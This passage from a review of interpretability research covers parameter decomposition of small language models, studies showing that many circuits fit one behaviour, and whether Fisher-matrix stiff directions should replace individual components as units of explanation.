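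The adversarial version, which Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in 2026, searches for such combinations. It repeatedly adjusts how much of each piece to remove, each time in the direction that increases the output error. Pieces with an importance of 1 must stay, and those with an importance of 0 can be removed entirely. Training then adjusts the pieces and their predicted importances to reduce the error the search found.

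The test is this strict because a decomposition could otherwise work like a lookup table, with a separate component for each training input that reproduced the network's output on that input when all the others were off. These components would fit perfectly but reveal nothing about how the network computes its outputs. The strict test rules them out because they would interfere with one another when several were on together. It also lets a researcher combine explanations: if one set of components explains one input and another set explains a second, both sets together should still give the right output for both inputs.

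### A small language model in about 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces, but only 9,972 were ever noticeably important. On average, each token needed 205 of those, or about 2%.

The next table shows how well the model predicts text when only some of its pieces are active. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

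| Active pieces | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The losses look similar, but a model limited to its important pieces predicts text only about as well as the original did after roughly a tenth of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues note that the pieces' effects vary continuously, although their method mostly sorts pieces into important and unimportant.

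The decomposition meets the third requirement only against a weak search. After 20 search steps, the model's predictions differed from the original ones by a KL divergence of 0.83, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The divergence was 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues want a more robust decomposition, but not a completely robust one, because a strong enough search can exploit accidental interference between pieces that an input doesn't use. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

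Many of the pieces in the attention layers span several heads. In one layer, a single head directed most of its attention to the previous token, so researchers would usually call it the "previous token head". But one pair of pieces accounted for attention to recent tokens in that head and in several others. Removing the pair's contribution eliminated this attention in every head where it had been substantial. Another piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and mostly matters when "it" or "there" comes earlier. It acts mainly through one head and partly through a second.

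The adversarial test also changed what counted as a circuit. The original model assigns "her" a probability of 59% after "The princess lost". With only six pieces active, the probability rose to 90%, but it fell below 0.05% when the search could restore whichever combination of other pieces lowered it most. A set of 150 pieces still gave 44% under the same kind of test. The six pieces carry the information that a princess is female and that a pronoun may follow "lost", but they leave out most of the computation, including whatever suppresses competing answers.

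### Transcoders, repeated runs and a hand edit

A transcoder is a wide substitute for an MLP, meant to imitate it with only a few units active at a time. Transcoders trained in the usual way, each to match the output of its own layer, increased the language model's loss more than parameter decomposition did for the same number of active parts. The decomposition had an advantage in this comparison because it had been trained to match the model's final output.

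When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, the decomposition's clear advantage disappeared. In one comparison, the transcoders increased the loss by 0.23 and the decomposition increased it by 0.42. But these transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained under. Those trained only on clean activations from the original model increased the loss by about 3 when they received one another's slightly wrong outputs instead. The decomposition's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every condition. The transcoders seem to have learned partly to correct for particular errors, so this is reasonable evidence that the decomposition's pieces are closer to the model's own computation.

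The decomposition also depended less than transcoders did on how many pieces the researchers allowed. When they compared a small set of transcoders with one eight times as large, 57% of the units in the small set had more than one close match in the large set, which suggests that the larger set had split those units. For two decompositions that also differed eightfold in capacity, the figure was 2.7%.

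Agreement between repeated runs was weaker. The researchers decomposed the same model again from a different random start and matched each piece with its closest counterpart. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, the average similarity was 0.48 for output patterns and 0.52 for input patterns, compared with about 0.13 for an untrained decomposition. For whole pieces, the average was 0.28, because both patterns must match. Transcoders with the usual training scored 0.81 when each replaced a single layer, but those trained on the final output scored 0.35 to 0.44.

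Some of this disagreement is harmless. For example, there are infinitely many correct ways to divide a two-by-two identity matrix into two pieces. But Bushnaq and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true set of mechanisms, and suggest that many decompositions might describe it equally faithfully. If so, a researcher can't treat a piece from a single run as a natural unit of the network without further evidence.

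In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers also edited the model by hand. They found a piece that is active after the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and replaced its output pattern with one that favours the letter "o", so that the model would turn emoticons into surprised faces. The edit worked, but a small addition to the same matrix, trained on 947 examples, produced the intended change with less effect on other text. When trained on only ten examples, the addition disturbed neighbouring text less than the hand edit did but unrelated text more. The researchers chose emoticons because a few pieces seemed to deal only with them, so the test shows that such an edit is possible but not that it would work for most behaviours.

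### Decomposing only the part of interest

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computing. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026) introduced a version that recovers only the pieces the model uses on a chosen set of inputs. It puts the rest of each weight matrix into one large catch-all component.

Training alternates between the chosen inputs and general text. On the chosen inputs, the adversarial search can remove any amount of the catch-all, so the small pieces must reproduce the output without relying on it. On general text, the catch-all stays fully active. The general text is necessary because a narrow set of inputs leaves much of each piece undetermined. When the researchers trained without it, the pieces reproduced the chosen outputs correctly, but removing any of them badly disrupted other text.

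They first tested the method on toy networks, then on the same four-layer language model with just two short prompts of Python code. They then ran a broader test on that model with examples of CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. They recovered 1,638 pieces, using about 7% of the computing that the full decomposition had required. A model made only of these pieces predicted CSS much like the original but failed on the other computer languages they tried and on English, where it tended to repeat "the".

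Next they studied how a 12-layer model completes the two Python prompts, which begin the common lines "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Removing the pieces specific to one line erased its ending but left predictions on other text almost unchanged. They then swapped the output patterns of two pairs of pieces. The edited model completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", and most other predictions hardly changed. The swap is stronger evidence than the deletion, because training had never tested the pieces in new arrangements. Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge, however, that short memorised phrases are an easy case.

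The choice of inputs also affects what counts as one piece. For the two Python lines, the targeted method found 77 pieces in the four-layer model, while the full decomposition used 1,708 for the same inputs. Two pieces that always act together on the chosen inputs can merge into one. Similarly, the number of parameters left in the PC12 model depended on which predictions Transtrum and Qiu wanted to preserve.

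The method also favours as few pieces as possible, so when a network has two mechanisms for the same job, it may keep one and leave the other in the catch-all. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small network that learned to copy a number in each of two layers, so that either layer was enough. The decomposition missed many of the pieces involved. They found no sign of this problem for the Python lines in the 12-layer model, but some preliminary evidence of it for CSS. Someone who used such a decomposition to delete dangerous knowledge might therefore remove one copy and leave another working.

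## Should interpretability study stiff combinations instead of components?

Bushnaq and colleagues argued that a network's flat directions can obscure its computation. Together with the results on models of cells, their point suggests a case for studying stiff combinations. The step from cells to networks is an inference that goes beyond what they claim. The case has four premises:

1. Explanations in terms of individual components are often not unique, because several of them fit the same behaviour.
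2. The behaviour does determine some combinations of weights or activations.
3. An explanation of a behaviour should describe what the behaviour determines.
4. The stiffest eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix are those combinations.

If all four premises hold, researchers should look for stiff eigenvectors instead of important units, heads or circuits. The evidence is fairly good for the first two but weak for the fourth.

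### Many circuits for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether explanations are unique in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Each circuit had 536 consistent readings on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations of the network.

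They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for units that carried out its steps. XOR has many algorithms, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They counted a match only if changing the units' activations altered the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches across two candidate algorithms, including some for each.

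When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, perhaps because less of the network was unused. Tiny networks trained on a single task may therefore exaggerate the problem of multiple readings.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2. In their main task, the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". After finding one circuit, they searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, and each ranked the right name higher every time with all other connections set to zero. They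 shared only 96 connections, about twice as many as two random selections of those sizes would.

The team found a circuit with three connections, none of which was essential, because they could still find another good circuit after removing any one of them.

The accuracy score is lenient because a circuit only has to rank the right name above the wrong one. Setting 96% of the connections to zero also puts the remaining components in a state that the model never normally enters, so a circuit might succeed by a route that contributes little in the intact model. Chen and colleagues argue instead that the circuits coexist in normal operation and that each is a valid way of carrying out the task.

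### Different circuits or different mechanisms?

Two circuits could have different connections and still perform the same computation. The explanation would then be unique, even though more than one wiring diagram could fit it.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) report this for a copying task. Each prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated tokens and then A B C again, and the model has to produce D. They made prompts from four ranges of token frequency and from a mixture of all four. They extracted three circuits for each kind of prompt in each of five Pythia models, which have 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

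The circuits differed between frequency ranges, but they also differed between repeated runs on the same range. Connections that appeared for only one range also helped with the others. In the four larger models, a core shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers checked that their tests could detect a difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. In six of these models the rules relied on different components, and the tests detected this difference. On the copying task, the tests could have missed accuracy differences below about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, or differences inside a component.

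Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the method and got a less reassuring result. Using GPT-2 small and the task with names, Mahale changed seven choices that an analyst has to make, such as how to disable a connection and how to score a circuit. Every option came from published software. Across the 7,561 settings that produced a circuit, the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. The circuits' functions agreed barely more than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is full agreement). The most common summary, from 41% of the settings, placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, while the next most common, from 28%, placed it in late layers.

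These two results conflict less than they seem to. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the inputs, while Mahale changed the criteria for a good circuit. Mahale's circuits also ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, and the smallest could hardly do everything the largest did. Among circuits of equal size, the summaries disagreed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits.

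The first premise therefore holds for wiring diagrams, but the evidence about mechanisms is mixed. The shared core in the copying task is a finding about components, and it held up under a serious test. However, Bayat Makou and colleagues did not search for circuits that avoid the core, as Chen and colleagues might have done, so the core may not be necessary.

Choosing larger or smaller components doesn't solve the problem either. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits in five language models. Circuits made of whole components recur across examples of the same task, but they are also largely the same across different tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples of it.

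### When the sum matters more than the neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied redundancy among neurons with two-step questions. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to identify the main character as Simba and then recall that Scar killed Simba's father. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The model then tended to answer "Simba". Replacing 12 random neurons in the same way never changed which answer the model preferred.

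Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested every subset. In many cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer.

| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the answer | Of those, questions where two separate subsets each did |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

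The neurons' separate effects were nearly additive, and a scaled sum of them explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. This suggests, though Yavuz doesn't propose it, that the answer depends on a weighted sum to which the neurons contribute partly interchangeably. Suppose the model scores "Scar" 4 points above "Simba" and each of the 12 neurons shifts the difference by 1 toward "Simba". Any five neurons are then enough to change the answer, and the 12 can supply two separate groups of five. If the difference is 7, changing the answer takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight overlap.

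The data roughly fit this. Separate subsets worked for 13 of 15 questions with a difference below 4, and for 4 of 13 questions with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a new test. If it holds, many questions have no unique set of responsible neurons, but the weighted sum is the same whichever subset we pick. This is the best evidence in these studies for looking at combinations.

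In another of Yavuz's experiments, on capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their activations with values from other questions had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model's preference depended on these activations, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about any particular city. The same could be true of a stiff combination, since the model's high sensitivity to it doesn't show what it represents.

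### What a language model's behaviour determines

The second premise holds only if behaviour determines something while leaving the components undetermined. Suppose one layer produces a list of activations h, and the next computes Wh. We can replace h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹, where D is any invertible matrix, without changing any output. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out that this can change the angles between activations, which researchers often use to measure similarity.

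The same freedom affects steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that vectors pointing in different directions can have identical effects in two equivalent versions of a network. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that anyone who calls a representation linear should say which changes count as changes of description only.

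The freedom to change coordinates has limits. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under standard assumptions, the final-layer activations of two models with identical behaviour differ only by an invertible linear map and a constant shift. Inside an MLP, a function such as ReLU acts on each hidden unit separately, so we can't generally mix units without changing the output. Individual hidden units are therefore more plausible as natural parts than individual coordinates between layers.

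Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, argues that a model's behaviour determines the geometry of its next-token probabilities, up to changes that leave the outputs the same. This geometry uses the Fisher–Rao distance, which measures how easily one could tell two sets of probabilities apart and doesn't depend on the coordinates we use for the activations.

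Picozzi compared ten models of several designs, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Picozzi measured the distance between each model's predictions for every pair of 200 sentence openings, then checked whether ranking the pairs by distance gave the same order across models. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88 for predictions and 0.62 for middle-layer activations.

This supports the second premise, but the shared structure is in the models' outputs. Accurate models of the same language should make similar predictions, and Picozzi derives the agreement from predictive accuracy. Two models could agree this way and still compute their predictions differently.

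The Fisher matrix can also measure how much a small change in activations alters the predictions. Picozzi found that, for the activations just before the output, the eigenvalues fall roughly in inverse proportion to their rank, at least from the 2nd to the 80th. If this rule held exactly for the first 80 directions, the top five would account for 46% of their total sensitivity. If each eigenvalue were instead a third of the one before, as in a typical sloppy spectrum, the top five would account for 99.6%. A short list of stiff directions would therefore miss much of what affects the output.

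In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) estimated the Fisher spectrum of the weights in all 144 attention heads and MLPs of Pythia-1B throughout training. They found no gap between important and unimportant directions, so any count of stiff directions again depends on the cutoff.

Picozzi also used the Fisher matrix for steering. Suppose two activation directions promote the desired behaviour equally well, but their Fisher values are 100 and 1. To achieve an effect of 1, the ordinary method moves 0.5 along each, which changes the model's predictions by ½(100 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.25), or about 12.6. The least disruptive step moves 0.01 along the first direction and 0.99 along the second, which changes the predictions by about 0.5.

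In real models, steering by this rule produced the same intended changes with 11 to 127 times less accumulated change in the predictions. Picozzi also calculated steering updates from four prompts and applied them to eight new ones. On average, these updates shifted the answers in the intended direction in all 24 combinations of model, goal and step size. They also disturbed a set of reference texts about three to six times less than ordinary steering did.

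These results show that the Fisher matrix is useful, but they don't support studying stiff directions. The method works by avoiding those directions where possible, because changes along them disrupt so much else. Picozzi also says the matrix measures how much a feature affects the output, not what the feature represents.

### A model with three weights

A very small model shows both the appeal of the proposal and its main danger:

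output = a·b·x + c·z

All three weights equal 1. The input x has a mean of zero and a variance of 1. The other input, z, is independent of x and equals 1 on one input in a thousand and 0 on the rest. With measurement noise of size 1, the sensitivities to the logarithms of a, b and c are x, x and z. Averaging their products over the inputs gives a Fisher matrix with three eigenvalues:

| Change in the log weights | Eigenvalue | What happens to the output |
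|---|---|---|
| Raise a and b together | 2 | It changes on nearly every input |
| Raise c | 0.001 | It changes on one input in a thousand |
| Raise a and lower b by the same factor | 0 | It never changes |

The outputs determine the product ab, but not a or b. If a were 10 and b were 0.1, every output would stay the same. But with the ordinary weights as parameters, the largest eigenvalue would then be about 100, with an eigenvector almost entirely along b, and someone might conclude that b was the important weight. With the logarithms of the weights, the three eigenvalues are the same as before, and a and b share the stiff direction equally. In this example, the combination is a better description than the individual weights.

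A cutoff based on the average would discard the weight c, because its eigenvalue is 2,000 times smaller than the largest. But deleting c removes the whole contribution of z on the rare inputs where z matters. Guidetti and colleagues call such directions "legitimate sloppy". When Merullo and colleagues removed OLMo-2's flat directions, the model lost arithmetic and rare facts, which may have depended on directions of this kind.

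Sampling makes the danger worse, because a random sample of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing no case where z equals 1. The estimated eigenvalue for c is then exactly zero, and the matrix does not distinguish c, which decides the rare cases, from the trade-off between a and b, which never affects the output. If the researcher uses only the rare inputs, the eigenvalues are 2, 1 and 0, and c is clearly important.

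### The weights are already known

Stiff combinations were valuable in biology because researchers had to estimate unknown constants from limited data. Interpretability researchers don't have this problem when they have access to a network, because they can read its weights exactly.

A defender can reply that the same matrix also measures relevance. An eigenvalue of zero means that changing the weights along its eigenvector doesn't affect the chosen outputs, whether or not we know the weights. Someone explaining those outputs can therefore ignore the separate values of a and b, even though both are known.

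This reply works for questions about outputs, but researchers can also measure values inside a network. If they record the intermediate value ax as well as the output, with the same noise, the eigenvalues become 2.6, 0.38 and 0.001, so the data determine a and b separately. If another part of the network uses ax, the value of a matters for that part too.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, that what researchers can identify depends on how they can interact with a system. For example, a magnetised iron filing looks and weighs the same as an ordinary one, but behaves differently near a magnet. Biologists can rarely measure every intermediate quantity in a cell, whereas interpretability researchers can record any activation in a network. The analogy with cells is therefore weakest for questions about how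 a network reaches its answer.

### Which inputs and which outputs?

Stiffness also depends, sometimes strongly, on the inputs used to measure it. Ji and colleagues studied how Pythia-1B closes nested brackets. They first used interventions to identify a circuit of 26 components, then estimated the learning coefficient of every component. On the bracket task, ranking components by this estimate matched the effects of removing them fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64. On natural text containing brackets, where they had not identified a circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

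Bernstein and colleagues note that averages also dilute directions that matter for only a few inputs. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* argues that the structure of the data causes much of the sloppiness of networks. If so, we should expect different data to give different stiff directions.

One reply is that every explanation concerns some behaviour, so researchers should specify which one, as Transtrum and Qiu did when they reduced the PC12 model. Researchers could also compute a separate Fisher matrix for each kind of input and keep any direction that is stiff for at least one of them. In the model with three weights, this would keep both ab and c. But researchers would need to know the rare kinds of input in advance, and a safety researcher may be looking for behaviour that appears only on inputs nobody thought to include.

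### Small changes and large interventions

The Fisher matrix describes the effects of small changes, but researchers usually test explanations by removing whole parts of the model. In the three-weight model, deleting *a*, *b* or both changes the squared output error by 1 on average. For deleting both, the Fisher matrix for the ordinary weights predicts a change of 4.

The opposite mistake occurs when components can compensate for one another's removal. Ji and colleagues found that removing all eight attention heads in the first layer did far more damage than the separate removals added together. Across training, changes in the heads' summed sensitivities had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the summed effects of separate removals, but 0.03 with changes in the effect of removing all eight.

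For single components, local measurements do much better. Ji and colleagues also measured how strongly the predictions responded when they slightly scaled a component's output. Through training, this response closely followed the effect of removing the component, with a correlation of 0.98 after they accounted for general trends. Picozzi switched off individual features in Pythia-410M in 303 tests. The predicted changes in the output matched the ranking of the actual changes almost perfectly (0.997), better than the features' activation strength did (0.896).

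The predictions gradually become less accurate as interventions get larger. As Picozzi's steering steps grew, their advantage over ordinary steering fell from 92% of what was predicted to 86% and then 76%. Local sensitivity therefore seems a good way to choose what to test, but it can't replace tests that remove several parts together.

### What remains of the proposal

The fourth premise fails even when the inputs are well chosen and the changes are small, because the Fisher matrix's eigenvectors must be perpendicular and a network's mechanisms need not be. In the earlier example with jobs A and B, each of the two eigenvectors mixed both jobs equally. The Fisher matrix can show which changes affect a behaviour even if its eigenvectors don't correspond to meaningful parts of the network.

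The third premise also needs qualifying, because researchers may want to explain how a network reaches its answer as well as what the answer depends on. Two networks can compute the same product in different ways, just as Transtrum and Qiu's pair of three-protein networks gave the same response through different wiring.

The evidence above suggests a narrower proposal that survives these objections, although none of the works cited here states it in this form. Researchers would first specify the inputs and the measure of behaviour, including rare cases that matter. They would treat two explanations as equivalent if the differences between them did not affect this behaviour, unless the question was about the internal steps. They would then look for combinations, perpendicular or not, that strongly affect behaviour on at least some inputs. The parameter components described in the previous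 section are one attempt at this. Finally, the proposed combinations would have to predict the results of large interventions, including joint ones.

Researchers taking this approach would report the product ab and the weight c for the three-weight model. For Yavuz's questions, they would report a weighted sum and the level at which the answer changes, instead of a list of 12 neurons. Individual components would still matter because researchers measure and intervene on them.

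Joshi and colleagues defend part of this proposal. They argue that an interpretability claim should specify the quantity it concerns, the interventions it covers and the explanations that fit the evidence equally well. They don't argue that researchers should use stiffness to choose which quantities to study.

How much a researcher gains from studying stiff combinations depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that several incompatible explanations may be acceptable if each is good enough for prediction and control. For example, someone who wants to change one of a model's answers can use any group of neurons that works. Mahale is concerned with audits, where having thousands of circuits to choose from is a serious problem because two competent analysts should reach the same conclusion about the same system.

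Components and combinations also differ less sharply than the proposal suggests. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats both features and circuits as basic concepts of the field. A feature is often a direction in activation space that involves many neurons, so researchers who study features are already studying combinations. They mostly choose features because few are active at once or because a person can interpret them. Measuring sensitivity would give them another way to check whether the model's behaviour depends on the features they find.
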